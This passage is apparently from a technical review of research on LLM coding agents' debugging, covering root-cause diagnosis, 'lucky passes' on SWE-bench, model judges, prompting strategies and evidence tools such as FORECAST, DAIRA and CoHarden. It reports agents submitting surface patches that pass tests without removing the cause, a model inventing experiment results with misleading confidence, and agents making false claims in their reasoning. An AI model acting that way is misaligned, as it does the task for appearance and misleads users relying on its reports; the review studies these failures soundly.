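Evidence scores can also serve as a reward in training. Kwok and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, rewarding correct answers more when the agent had inspected the evidence for them. Accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of correct answers without support fell from 16.3% to 5.4%. Training the model only to imitate reference investigations lowered its accuracy to 17.1%, and more than half of its correct answers were unsupported.

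### Untidy work and unfounded answers

For ordinary bug fixes, nobody has a map of how the fault spread. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, therefore compare a run with other successful runs on the same task. They used OpenHands with eight models from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, and built their references as follows:

1. Fixed rules label each action as exploration, implementation, verification or organisation. The label depends on what came before. Reading a file is exploration at first, but verification if the agent has already edited that file.
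2. A program merges five passing runs into one graph. Equivalent actions become a single node, and the graph branches where the runs took different routes.
3. The program scores another run from 0 to 100. The run earns points for covering the graph and for working in a sensible order, and loses them for backtracking and repeated attempts. Passing the tests adds 10 points.

Sahoo and colleagues call a passing run with a score below 47 a "Lucky Pass". Of 1,136 passing runs on 47 tasks, 122 (10.7%) were Lucky Passes. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

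A low score shows that a run was untidy or unusual, not that it lacked a sound diagnosis. In one Django task, GPT-4.1 made the correct one-line fix at step 6 and saw the tests pass at step 43. It then wasted money on 57 more steps reading the same directories, but the fix wasn't luck. In a task on Sphinx, a documentation tool, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced the bug, fixed it and verified the fix. The run still counts as lucky because it overlaps too little with the reference runs. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and put 15 of the 122 lucky runs in a category for valid but different approaches. Without these, the overall rate of lucky runs is 9.4%.

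The score can also be too high. The agent that deletes everything except digits from the prices could read the parser, edit it once and run the tests, in the right order. If the reference runs took similar steps, the agent would get an excellent score despite its wrong diagnosis. The references are runs that passed the tests, so some of them may also contain surface patches.

The category closest to a surface patch is "incomplete implementation", which covers 41 runs, or 3.6% of those that passed. The program assigns it based on the steps in the run, without checking whether the patch removes the cause. In one of these runs, on the Python library Requests, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug but never edited the library's source code. The run should have failed, because SWE-bench requires each task to have tests that fail on the old code. Either the log is missing an edit or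 the tests were already passing. The same task accounts for 16 of the 122 lucky passes, so an error in it would noticeably affect the total.

A high lucky rate is therefore a reason to read a model's runs more closely, especially if the model often skips verification. The rate doesn't measure how many of the model's fixes rest on a wrong diagnosis.

### How far to trust a model as judge

Reading thousands of trajectories takes people too long, so researchers often leave it to a model. The model's reliability depends on what it has to judge. Yao and colleagues tested the agent that operates the repaired web applications by running it on versions known to be buggy or fixed. With the default, GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, the target test passed on about 0.2% of the buggy versions and 99.8% of the versions with the reference fix. That is excellent, although half-working patches by other agents may be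 harder to judge. In the main text, they report no such check for the judge that decides whether an agent found the root cause, which is a much less clear-cut question.

For *Beyond Fault Localization*, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the purpose of 92,501 database queries. Two people reviewed 1,000 of the labels and agreed with each other on 98% of them (kappa 0.73). After a senior author settled their disagreements, 96% of the labels stood. For labels of reasoning failures, two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of a sample of 180, but kappa was only 0.53.

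Kappa can be much lower than the raw agreement because it counts only agreement beyond chance. In the same study, two reviewers each accepted about 97% of the true graphs, and accepting graphs at random at that rate would have produced about 94% agreement. They agreed on 97.4%, which gives a kappa of 0.59. All these reviewers also saw a proposed label or graph and only had to accept or reject it, which makes agreement easier than it would be if they labelled from scratch.

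Agreement on one kind of label is little evidence that another kind is correct. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions for Sahoo and colleagues and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93). The program's labels matched their consensus in 93.8% of cases. But the labellers only judged what type of action each one was, such as exploration or verification. Nobody checked by hand whether the 122 passes classed as lucky were really lucky.

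In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues found that model judges sometimes reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. They propose comparing a judge's reasons, as well as its verdicts, with those of people. This matters most when the judge has been given the true cause, because it can then mark a diagnosis as correct when the right file name appears in the trajectory, even if the agent mentioned the file only to rule it out.

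Where possible, an evaluator should therefore use records that need no judge, such as which tables or logs the agent opened. Where a judge is needed, people can also label a sample of runs without seeing the model's labels or whether the run passed. The sample should include successful runs, because judges can report mistakes in those too, as they did in the study by Shen and colleagues.

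## Prompting a model to look for other causes

A prompt can try to stop a model from overlooking the true cause or from wrongly rejecting it. Debugging prompts often mix four instructions. For the price program, they could look like this:

- Find the root cause: don't edit anything until you can explain why `total` receives `None`.
- List several hypotheses: name three causes in different parts of the system that could each produce this crash.
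- Argue for and against: for each suspected cause, give two facts that support it and two that count against it.
- Start again elsewhere: your change to `parse_price` didn't work, so look for the fault somewhere else.

A model told to find the root cause can follow that instruction by tracing a single chain of causes backward, without ever looking beyond the parser. Asking it to list hypotheses or to start again from a different place can lead it to consider causes outside that chain. Asking it to argue for and against each hypothesis adds no new causes, but might stop it from dismissing the right one.

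### Scientific debugging

In scientific debugging, a method that Zeller recommends to human programmers, you keep a log of each hypothesis, the prediction that follows from it, an experiment, the observation and the conclusion. Kang, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging*, turned this method into a prompt for ChatGPT:

1. The model receives an explanation of the method, the faulty function, a failing test, the error message and any bug report.
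2. It writes a hypothesis, a prediction and an experiment, which is either a debugger command that prints a value or a small change to the code.
3. A separate program runs the experiment and returns the real result.
4. The model decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. It then proposes another one or writes a repair, after at most three rounds.

They compared this loop with simply asking the same model for a repair. Each method could produce ten patches per bug, and the table shows how many bugs each repaired correctly:

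| Bugs | Direct request | Scientific debugging |
|---|---|---|
| 200 short Python functions with an injected fault | 177 | 187 |
| Defects4J 1.2 (Java) | 87 | 76 |
| Defects4J 2.0 (Java) | 110 | 113 |

Overall, the model repaired 374 bugs with the direct request and 376 with the loop, so the loop didn't make it noticeably better at repairing bugs. Kang and colleagues mainly wanted repairs with explanations that developers could check, and they got those without losing accuracy.

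The real experiments in the loop did help. On the Python functions, 73% of runs produced a patch that passed the tests, compared with 63% when the model had to make up the results of its experiments. Making up results also made the model's confidence misleading. With real results, runs in which the model declared the debugging finished were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pass the tests than other runs, but with invented results they were 11 points less likely.

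The model always had the faulty function in front of it, so this experiment can't show whether such a prompt would get a model to search other components.

### Root-cause instructions in deployed agents

Developers of coding agents now routinely ask for root-cause fixes. OpenAI has shipped Codex with an instruction to fix problems at the root cause where possible, instead of applying surface patches. In *sde-prompt-agentic*, a prompt shared on a public hub for coding assistants, luna-asksage tells the model to look for the root cause and keep debugging as long as that takes.

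OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5.3-Codex is more specific. It forbids catching errors broadly, silently filling in default values, and returning early on bad input without logging it. These rules are easier to check than a general request for the root cause, and they would clearly rule out the guard in `total`.

None of these documents reports how well the root-cause instruction works. The closest result is in OpenAI's guide for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, whose pass rate on SWE-bench Verified rose by 4% when it was prompted to write out an explicit plan. But planning is not the same as finding a root cause, and models that reason internally before they answer, unlike GPT-4.1, may gain less. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared long and short framework instructions and found that the gap shrank as models got stronger, but they didn't isolate the effect of a root-cause instruction either.

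### Eight approaches to the same bug

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, by Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, contains a much more detailed root-cause instruction. The paper is from September 2026, but it uses a fairly small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters. The model ran in a simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, on all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

The researchers had the agent attempt every issue eight times, each time with a different preamble, a page of instructions in front of the usual prompt. One preamble asks for ordinary good engineering. The others prescribe:

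- writing a failing test before each change
- describing the expected behaviour as concrete scenarios
- working in small steps and testing after each one
- combining small steps with tests written first
- finding the root cause
- checking how the repair handles unusual inputs
- exploring the code widely before editing, and ranking the two or three likeliest places for the fix

The root-cause preamble forbids any edit until the model can name the cause and explain the whole chain from there to the symptom. The model has to work through six steps:

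1. Write a short script that reliably reproduces the failure.
2. Trace the failure backward to the line where the program's state first goes wrong.
3. State the cause as a claim about particular lines that an experiment could disprove. A vague statement about "None handling" doesn't count.
4. Predict which inputs will fail and which will pass, and run them. If the prediction is wrong, revise the hypothesis.
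5. Correct the code at the origin instead of writing a surface patch.
6. Check that the original failure, related inputs and the project's tests all pass.

This is a good description of backward tracing, and step 4 is a real experiment. A model that follows it on the price program would have to predict that "2,500" fails too. But nothing in it prompts the model to check whether the fault lies in another system.

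The paper gives no separate score for this preamble or any other. Even if it did, a comparison with the ordinary preamble would be hard to interpret, because the ordinary preamble also includes instructions to form a root-cause hypothesis, confirm it and fix the underlying cause.

Across all eight preambles, the agent produced a correct patch for 305 of the 500 issues (61.0%), more than with any single one. Varying the instructions probably helped, because eight ordinary attempts by the same model include a correct patch for only about 48% of the issues, judging by the paper's figures for the two parts of the benchmark. However, the two experiments had different budgets.

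But the researchers counted an issue as solved if any of the eight patches passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Someone who runs the eight preambles on a new bug has no such tests, so they get up to eight different patches without knowing which, if any, is correct.

### Trying other places

Mohsin and colleagues also tested procedures that return a single result, including several that push the agent towards new places in the code. In the planned search, the model first ranks the likely places for the fix, and each attempt must then work at one of them. Bans stop the agent from either repeating a failed edit or returning to a place that the evidence has ruled out. The baselines are plain retries.

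| Procedure | Issues solved, of 500 | Places tried per issue | Agent steps per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 189 | – | 219 |
| Attempts planned across several places | 210 | 2.46 | 659 |
| Blind retries | 213 | – | 656 |
| Bans on failed edits | 217 | 1.84 | 606 |
| Independent retries | 221 | – | 591 |
| Bans on places | 225 | 1.86 | 585 |
| Eight samples | 234 | about 2.0 | 1,179 |
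| Differential verification | 264 | 1.75 | 503 |

Mohsin and colleagues conclude that trying different places helps only when the results of earlier attempts guide the choice of place. They point out that bans on places did best, followed by bans on edits, blind retries and planned search. This ranking leaves out the independent retries, which solved only four fewer issues than the bans on places and four more than the bans on edits.

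All these gaps could easily be chance. If a procedure solves about 44% of 500 issues, and we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference between two procedures is √(2 × 0.44 × 0.56 / 500) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. The largest gap among the five procedures that solved between 210 and 225 issues is 15 issues, or 3.0 points, which is about one standard error. Two equally good procedures would differ by at least this much in roughly a third of comparisons. The two baselines already differ by 8 issues.

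The runs aren't independent, because every procedure was tested on the same 500 issues. A paired comparison would be more precise, but it requires knowing how many issues only one of the two procedures solved. If there were only 60 such issues for the planned search and the bans on places, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and the gap between them would be almost two standard errors. The four-issue gap between bans and independent retries would still be too small to distinguish from chance.

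A ban can also push a model towards a surface patch. Suppose an agent's first change makes `parse_price` remove spaces instead of commas. The program still crashes, and if a ban now excludes the parser, the easiest change left is the guard in `total`. To avoid this, Mohsin and colleagues ban a place only if the agent's script for reproducing the bug passes both with and without the patch, not just because an edit there failed.

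Even that is weak evidence, because the script may never trigger the bug. The researchers acknowledge this in a code comment, but in the prompt they still tell the model that execution has ruled the place out. The model must change a different file or function. It may return to a banned place only if it explains why the earlier attempt failed and how the new one differs.

### Comparing the code with and without the patch

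The best procedure in the table, differential verification, combines up to eight pairs of a place and a repair approach with a stricter check on each patch. The agent writes a script that reproduces the bug, and the system runs it twice, once on the patched code and once with the patch removed. It then scores the patch:

- If the script fails without the patch and passes with it, the score is 1.0. It rises to 1.2 if the project's existing tests also pass and the script executes the changed lines.
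- If the script passes with the patch but the other run gives no clear result, the score is 0.3.
- If the script passes both times, the score is 0 and the system drops that place.

The search stops once a patch scores at least 1.0. This procedure solved 264 issues, while eight ordinary samples solved 234, and it took 48% as many agent steps. The gap of 6.0 percentage points is about 1.9 standard errors if we treat the runs as independent, which is much stronger evidence than the other gaps provide, though not conclusive.

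The researchers also removed parts of the procedure one at a time. Without the second run, on the unpatched code, the procedure solved only 237 issues. When it kept every place as a candidate, it solved 256. Without early stopping, it still solved 264 but needed 728 steps per solved issue instead of 503. The procedure's advantage seems to come from judging patches better. It can't come from searching more places, since the procedure tried fewer places per issue than the planned search did.

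A surface patch can still get the top score. If the script checks only whether the price program crashes, the script fails on the old code and passes once the guard is in `total`. The existing tests pass too, so the patch scores 1.2 and the search ends with the total still wrong.

### Training a model to search more widely

Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model on 5,061 examples taken from its own runs on 230 of the issues. They gave more weight to examples with correct patches, few steps and signs of exploration, such as recovering after a ban. These are the results on the other 270 issues:

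| Version of the model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts | Different places in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 46.7% | 1.41 |
| Trained without extra weight for exploration | 34.8% | 50.4% | 1.74 |
| Trained with extra weight for exploration | 35.2% | 51.1% | 1.98 |

Training clearly made the search wider, but the extra weight for exploration accounts for only one more solved issue with one attempt (95 instead of 94) and two more with eight.

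A second stage of training used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct patches and for writing tests that catch wrong ones. This raised the single-attempt success rate to 43.0%. The rate was 1.5 points lower when the researchers left the exploration terms out of the reward, and 4.9 points lower when they left out the comparison with deliberately wrong patches. This again suggests that better checking helps more than wider search, although with 270 issues either difference could be due to chance.

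### Clearing the conversation

Another way to start again is to delete the failed attempts from the model's context and give it only the original problem. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, propose a formula for when to do this. They assume that the effectiveness of each further debugging attempt falls exponentially:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt)

E₀ is the share of problems the model solves on its first try, t is the number of debugging attempts, and λ is the rate at which its effectiveness decays. The model loses θ percent of its initial effectiveness after ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11, so it loses half its effectiveness after 0.62 attempts and 80% after 1.44. Rounded up, the formula gives a fresh start after one attempt for a 50% loss or two for an 80% loss.

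They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions that a model writes from descriptions. Each of nine models had six attempts in total, with or without a restart. Restarting at the 80% point improved the final results of all nine, by 0.4 to 9.1 percentage points. Restarting at the 50% point improved seven, while Codestral 22B and Devstral 24B each solved one fewer problem. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most from the earlier restart, rising from 72.6% to 82.3%.

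The falling curve doesn't prove that a model is stuck on one idea, because models solve the easy problems first. Later attempts face harder problems, so the success rate would fall even if every attempt were fresh. The improvement after a restart is better evidence that the old conversation was making the models' attempts worse. Adnan and Kuhn describe this improvement as a return to exploring other solutions, but they didn't measure whether the new attempts used different ideas.

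They also didn't compare their restart points with arbitrary ones, so the formula itself may add little. The timing could matter more for coding agents, which lose everything they have learned about a large codebase when they restart. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting every run at step 10 would do more harm than good. Each HumanEval problem is a single function, so the cause of a bug is never in another component. The nine models were also small, and those with a size in their names had at most 24 billion parameters.

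### Arguing for and against

*FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025) uses for-and-against prompting to debug hardware designs. Engineers write a rule that a design must obey, and a checking program looks for a sequence of events that breaks it. FVDebug traces that sequence backward and builds a graph of which signal values caused which. For each signal in the graph, a language model, o3-mini, must give at least two reasons to suspect the signal and at least two reasons not to, then decide whether it is the root cause, a symptom or normal.

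In one example, a circuit adds up numbers. A signal called `ready_add` should be on when there is a new number to add, but the code had the condition backward. With an ordinary prompt, the model confirmed that the signal's value followed from the code and reported no bug. When it had to argue both sides, it noticed that the condition itself made little sense and marked the signal as a probable root cause. The instruction should prevent mistakes like the first one, where the model examined the cause and dismissed it.

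The results on all 38 failures are less impressive:

| Measure | Without for-and-against | With for-and-against |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the best hypothesis, from 0 to 1 | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Agreement between the ranking of hypotheses and their true quality (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect) | 0.634 | 0.708 |
| First proposed repair works | 24 | 27 |
| At least one of five repairs works | 33 | 33 |

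The instruction didn't help the system find better hypotheses. It may have helped the system rank its hypotheses and choose the first repair, but a difference of three failures could easily be chance. On two harder failures in a processor design, the quality of the best hypothesis rose from 0.644 to 0.713, but two failures are too few to support a conclusion.

The prompt is also one-sided. It includes a warning that the model tends to assume signals are normal, and an instruction to look harder for reasons to be suspicious. Any improvement might come from the warning and instruction rather than from weighing both sides.

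FVDebug also has a stage that resembles listing several hypotheses. It starts a hypothesis for each suspicious signal, lets the model look for evidence about each, and then ranks them. Without this stage, the quality of the best hypothesis fell from 0.956 to 0.795, and the share of first repairs that worked fell from 71.1% to 64.3%. But the stage also gathers new evidence, so these results don't show that a list alone helps. When Riddell and colleagues required three causes in every answer, models often padded the list.

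Another problem with the comparison is that Bai and colleagues may have tested the version without this stage on fewer failures. No whole number of cases out of 38 gives 64.3%, but 18 out of 28 does.

### Permission to make no change

An instruction can change what a model does without changing the result. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 issues from SWE-bench Verified and applied the reference patch before the agent started, so the right response was to leave the code alone, apart from tests and comments. With only the issue text as a prompt, five models in four agent harnesses made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

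The researchers then compared four prompts with two of the models. The last two columns show how many bugs the agents solved with the same prompts when the bugs were still there:

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 left fixed code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left fixed code alone | Sonnet 4.6 solved real bugs | GPT-5.4 mini solved real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% | 72.0% | 60.8% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% | 70.0% | 69.0% |
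| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% | 72.5% | 65.5% |

Asking the agents to reproduce the bug did not reduce needless edits, and it made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The agents did act on the instruction. For example, Sonnet 4.6 reproduced the issue before editing in 70.0% of runs, up from 42.5% with the issue text alone. In 79.5% of runs with this prompt, it recognised that the bug was already fixed, almost as often as with the prompt that allowed it to make no change (81.0%), but it then edited the code more often than with that prompt. Telling it that making no change was acceptable did reduce needless edits.

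More thinking made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini left already fixed code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at the highest.

But the permission made agents more likely to leave half-fixed bugs as they were. Gloaguen and colleagues applied incorrect patches by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, to 150 issues, so the code still needed fixing. With the issue text alone, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With permission to make no change, these rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Sonnet 4.6 solved only 8.7% and 6.0% of these bugs with the two prompts, and GPT-5.4 mini only 5.3% and 2.9%. Without the incorrect patches, they solved 27.3% and 24.4% of the same bugs.

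An agent reviewing an earlier surface patch that added the guard to `total` won't be able to reproduce the reported crash. If the prompt allows the agent to stop at that point, it should also include an instruction to check that the total is correct.

A debugging prompt could also tell the model that it may report a cause outside the code it can edit, such as the shop's export setting. That might prevent some surface patches, but Gloaguen and colleagues didn't test this.

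### Asking the model to review its patch

Root-cause instructions can also come after the repair. Mohsin and colleagues had their agent audit each finished patch up to three times. They instructed it to assume that the patch was wrong, check whether each edit removed the cause or only hid a symptom, and try unusual inputs. The agent changed no code in 78% to 85% of the audits. It solved 184 issues with this procedure, compared with 189 in the single-attempt experiment, and used almost five times as many steps per solved issue.

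A stronger agent may benefit more from a review. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested whether agents anticipate problems that the task description doesn't mention. In Claude Code and Codex, the researchers tried a prompt that asks the agent to consider edge cases and missing details from the start, a review after the patch, and both together. The early prompt and the review each helped agents catch some of the problems they had missed, but often made them do worse on the original task. In one case, a Claude Opus model anticipated a later fix, but its extra clean-up made the tests for the original task fail.

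Agents respond much better to a specific correction. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traced defects in agents' patches to false claims in their reasoning. When a single message corrected one such claim before the agent submitted its patch, the agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, typically by revising about 13 lines.

This success rate depends on knowing which claim to correct. Most false claims never affect the patch, and in a third of the failing patches the researchers couldn't trace any defect to a false claim. A general prompt to reconsider leaves the model to find the mistake on its own. The alternative is to give the model evidence from outside its own reasoning, such as the cause chains from real executions in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*.

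## Giving the model evidence about the cause

A model given only instructions still has to infer from the source code what the program did when it failed. Researchers remove the need for this by running the program, recording what happens and showing the model the record.

### Comparing failing runs with passing ones

Smytzek, Zeller and two colleagues do this with a tool called FORECAST, which they present in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*. The tool needs at least one test that fails because of the bug. It uses no language model, and it works in three steps:

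1. It runs the failing tests, along with passing tests that execute some of the same code. It records details such as which conditions were true, what each function returned and where each variable got its value.
2. It merges all the runs into one tree of function calls. Where failing and passing runs reach the same call, it picks the detail that separates them best. It also notes calls that only the failing runs make.
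3. It keeps up to ten of these differences, puts them in order of execution and adds them to the issue text, each with its file, line and score.

The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(tp × tn − fp × fn) / √((tp + fp)(tp + fn)(tn + fp)(tn + fn))

Here tp and fn count the failing observations with and without the detail, and fp and tn count the passing observations with and without it. A detail that appears in every failing observation and no passing one scores 1. A detail that appears in both of two failing observations and in one of four passing ones scores (2 × 3 − 1 × 0) / √(3 × 2 × 4 × 3) ≈ 0.71. FORECAST drops details that score below 0.6, unless nothing scores higher.

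For the price program, the list could show that `parse_price` returned `None` in the failing run and in none of the passing runs. It couldn't include the export setting, because no test runs the ordering system. This kind of evidence therefore helps with backward tracing through code that the tests execute, but the agent still has to do any lateral exploration beyond that code unaided.

The researchers' "cause chain" is a list of differences. FORECAST never changes anything in the program to see whether the failure stops, so it can't tell a cause from a side effect. An irrelevant detail can even get a perfect score. In the researchers' example, a calculator adds when it should subtract. The only item that scored 1.00 described how a multiplication read its left operand. A more useful item, which scored 0.66, showed that only a failing run called the subtraction code from the multiplication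 code. No item identified the faulty line, because a passing test, 1 − 0, also runs it and happens to get the right answer.

### What the lists added

The researchers tested FORECAST on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from SWE-bench. They used five agents with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5 27B, and neither model reasoned before answering. The table shows the share of issues solved without and with the list, and the gain in percentage points:

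| Agent | Haiku 4.5 | Gain | Qwen3.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeRover | 59.7% → 70.0% | 10.3 | 44.3% → 64.3% | 20.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.0% → 67.0% | 11.0 | 40.3% → 65.3% | 25.0 |
| SWE-agent | 53.3% → 71.3% | 18.0 | 23.0% → 54.3% | 31.3 |
| RepairAgent | 44.3% → 89.3% | 45.0 | 16.7% → 56.7% | 40.0 |
| Agentless | 29.0% → 56.7% | 27.7 | 31.7% → 40.0% | 8.3 |
| All five | 48.5% → 70.9% | 22.4 | 31.2% → 56.1% | 24.9 |

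All ten gains are statistically significant, and they persisted when the researchers repeated the runs. RepairAgent's 89.3% isn't comparable with the other agents' results, because RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover run the developers' tests while they work, and the same tests determine whether a patch counts.

With either model, agents that did better without the list gained less from it, except for Agentless. This is partly because a stronger agent has fewer unsolved issues left. Excluding RepairAgent, the net gain is about a third of the unsolved issues with both models. Today's strongest models might gain much less than Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, but the experiment didn't include them.

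### Did the lists give the fix away?

FORECAST made its lists from the benchmark's hidden tests, so the lists could have leaked the answer. To check, the researchers compared them with the reference patches. In 166 of the 300 issues, the list named a file that the reference patch changes, and in 37 it named a line in a passage that the patch changes. Only four lists contained a condition on an edited line or a value that appears only in the patch's new lines. One of the researchers read these four and found that none stated the fix. The gain was also nearly as large when the list named no file from the reference patch, at 20.7 points instead of 23.7 with Haiku 4.5 and 22.8 instead of 26.6 with Qwen3.5.

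The researchers then gave two of the agents, running on Qwen3.5, other information in place of the list. The numbers are issues solved out of 300, and those for no addition and for the full list are averages of three runs:

| Added to the issue text | mini-SWE-agent | RepairAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 118.0 | 51.7 |
| The list from another issue in the same project | 119 | 54 |
| Only the places that the list names | 125 | 66 |
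| The same items in random order | 150 | 96 |
| The failing tests and their output | 150 | – |
| The full list | 198.3 | 173.0 |
| The full list, the failing tests and their output | 234 | – |

A list from another issue didn't help, so the gain doesn't come from a longer prompt or from text that merely looks like a diagnosis. The locations alone added little, so the gain doesn't come mainly from knowing where to look either. The failing tests and their output accounted for 40% of mini-SWE-agent's gain, and anyone who already has a failing test can get that part without FORECAST. RepairAgent could run those tests anyway, but it gained more from the list than any other agent.

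There is little sign that the lists make a passing patch more likely to remove the root cause. One researcher compared 50 passing patches by mini-SWE-agent on Qwen3.5 with the reference patches, and judged that 43 behaved the same and 7 missed part of what the developers intended. The agent had also produced passing patches for 30 of these issues without the list. For those issues, 24 patches were correct with the list and 25 without it. FORECAST clearly produces more passing patches, but they need the same checks as any others.

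The gain could be smaller on new bugs, because the 300 issues are public and a list that points into familiar code may help a model remember the official fix. New bugs also often come without a failing test, so somebody has to write one first. Producing a list took a median of 40 minutes of computing time. With Haiku 4.5, the model cost per solved issue fell from $0.85 to $0.49.

### A matrix that became a number

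FORECAST collects its evidence before the agent starts, whereas *DAIRA* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide what to record. The agent, an extension of SWE-agent, writes a script that reproduces the bug and chooses which functions and modules to watch. A tool runs the script and records every call, return value and exception in them. The agent's own model then turns this record into a short report with a tree of the calls, the role of each important function and a summary of what happened.

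The main example is SymPy issue 17630, which concerns block matrices (matrices made of smaller matrices). When SymPy added blocks that contained only zeros, the result could be the number 0 instead of a matrix of zeros. A number has no rows or columns, so the calculation later crashed in `blockmatrix.py`.

The ordinary SWE-agent worked where the crash appeared. Its patch in `blockmatrix.py` turns each number 0 back into a matrix of zeros. DAIRA ran three traces instead:

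1. The first showed that a matrix of zeros became the number 0 partway through the calculation.
2. The second showed that the 0 came from `MatAdd.doit()`, the function that carries out matrix addition.
3. The third showed how that function builds its result.

DAIRA then corrected the addition in `matadd.py`, which was turning correct state into wrong state, so that adding matrices of zeros returns a matrix of zeros. SWE-agent's patch is like the guard in `total` that converts the price a second time. It repairs the value for one caller, but other code that adds such matrices can still receive the number 0. A test that adds two zero matrices directly, without a block matrix, should pass with DAIRA's patch and fail with SWE-agent's.

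Liu and colleagues chose this example to show the tool at its best. The results on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified are more mixed. The last two columns cover the 45 issues that human annotators expected to take a developer more than an hour:

| Model | All issues, SWE-agent | All issues, DAIRA | Hardest 45, SWE-agent | Hardest 45, DAIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 327 | 371 | 11 | 15 |
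| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 368 | 397 | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen-3-Coder Flash | 251 | 253 | 3 | 7 |

The paper reports a 133% improvement on the hardest issues for Qwen-3-Coder Flash, but that is only four more issues. This model was the weakest of the three and gained almost nothing overall, whereas with FORECAST the weaker model usually gained more. A likely reason is that DAIRA relies on the model to choose what to trace and to write the report, while FORECAST does the equivalent work in ordinary code.

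Raw traces barely helped the model. With DeepSeek V3.2, SWE-agent solved 65.4% of the issues and DAIRA solved 74.2%, but DAIRA solved only 65.8% when the model received the traces without the report. Part of the gain came from the workflow's instructions, because the agent solved 68.2% when it followed them without any tracing tool. The remaining 6 points are about two standard errors if we treat the runs as independent, so tracing probably helped.

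### Tests that reject wrong repairs

An agent can also produce evidence by writing a test that reproduces the bug, but such a test may accept wrong repairs. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) collected 1,104 generated tests that fail on the buggy code and pass with the reference patch. It had a model write many plausible but wrong patches for each issue, then split the tests into two halves by how many patches each accepted that the developers' test rejected. OpenHands, running on GPT-5-mini, solved 75.8% of the issues with a test from the stricter half and 67.3% without one. Tests from the other half left the rate unchanged at 69.5%. Tests that rejected even the reference patch lowered the rate from 44.5% to 40.9%.

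An agent's own test is especially risky, because it can contain the same misunderstanding as the patch. When OpenHands wrote the test and the patch in one session, both were wrong for 19.9% of the issues. If the errors were independent, this would have happened for 10.6%.

The researchers therefore developed CoHarden, which guides the agent through up to six rounds:

1. In round 0, the agent writes a test and may not edit the program. The prompt tells it to separate what the reporter observed from what the reporter believes about the cause.
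2. In round 1, the agent lists similar places in the code that may have the same fault. These include parallel implementations, functions that convert in the opposite direction, callers, and paired operations such as adding and clearing. It then traces inward from the symptom to the first layer where correct behaviour turns wrong, repairs that layer and applies the repair to every place on the list that shares the fault.
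3. After that, a model writes up to 12 wrong variants of the agent's repair. Some hide the symptom, some fix only part of the bug, some treat the test's input as a special case, and some replace the central operation with a similar one. CoHarden runs each variant against the new test and the previous one. If the new test accepts too many variants that the previous test rejected, or if the agent didn't change the test, the agent gets another round. It sees a variant that slipped through and must improve both the test and the repair.

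For the price program, one variant might be the special case for "1,200". To reject it, the agent would have to add another price to its test.

The list in round 1 resembles the search for sibling bugs in databases, and it can prevent an incomplete repair. But it finds more copies of the fault the agent already suspects, so it wouldn't lead the agent from the parser to the export setting.

CoHarden solved more of 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified than an agent that wrote a patch and a test in one session. The rate rose from 61.4% to 69.4% with GPT-5-mini, from 70.0% to 76.2% with GPT-5.4 and from 70.8% to 78.7% with Claude Opus 4.5, so the gain didn't clearly shrink for stronger models. With GPT-5-mini, the researchers also tried incomplete versions:

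| Procedure | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Patch and test in one session | 61.4% |
| CoHarden without writing the test first | 62.4% |
| CoHarden without the rounds against wrong variants | 61.0% |
| Five rounds of general "review and improve" feedback | 63.8% |
| Full CoHarden | 69.4% |

Neither main part helped much without the other. The researchers didn't remove the listing and tracing steps separately, but the results by round suggest that these steps added little alone. After round 1, which included both steps, the agent had solved 61.0% of the issues, no more than the baseline, whose prompt already mentioned that the cause might be in another module. The rate rose to 67.8% in round 2, when the agent first saw a wrong repair that its test had accepted. The prompt for that round also included a question about whether the agent had edited the deepest function that returns a wrong value,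 and repeated the instruction to check similar places. These reminders may explain part of the increase. Still, the pattern fits the results for differential verification, where better checks also helped more than trying more places.

### Keeping the reporter's theory apart

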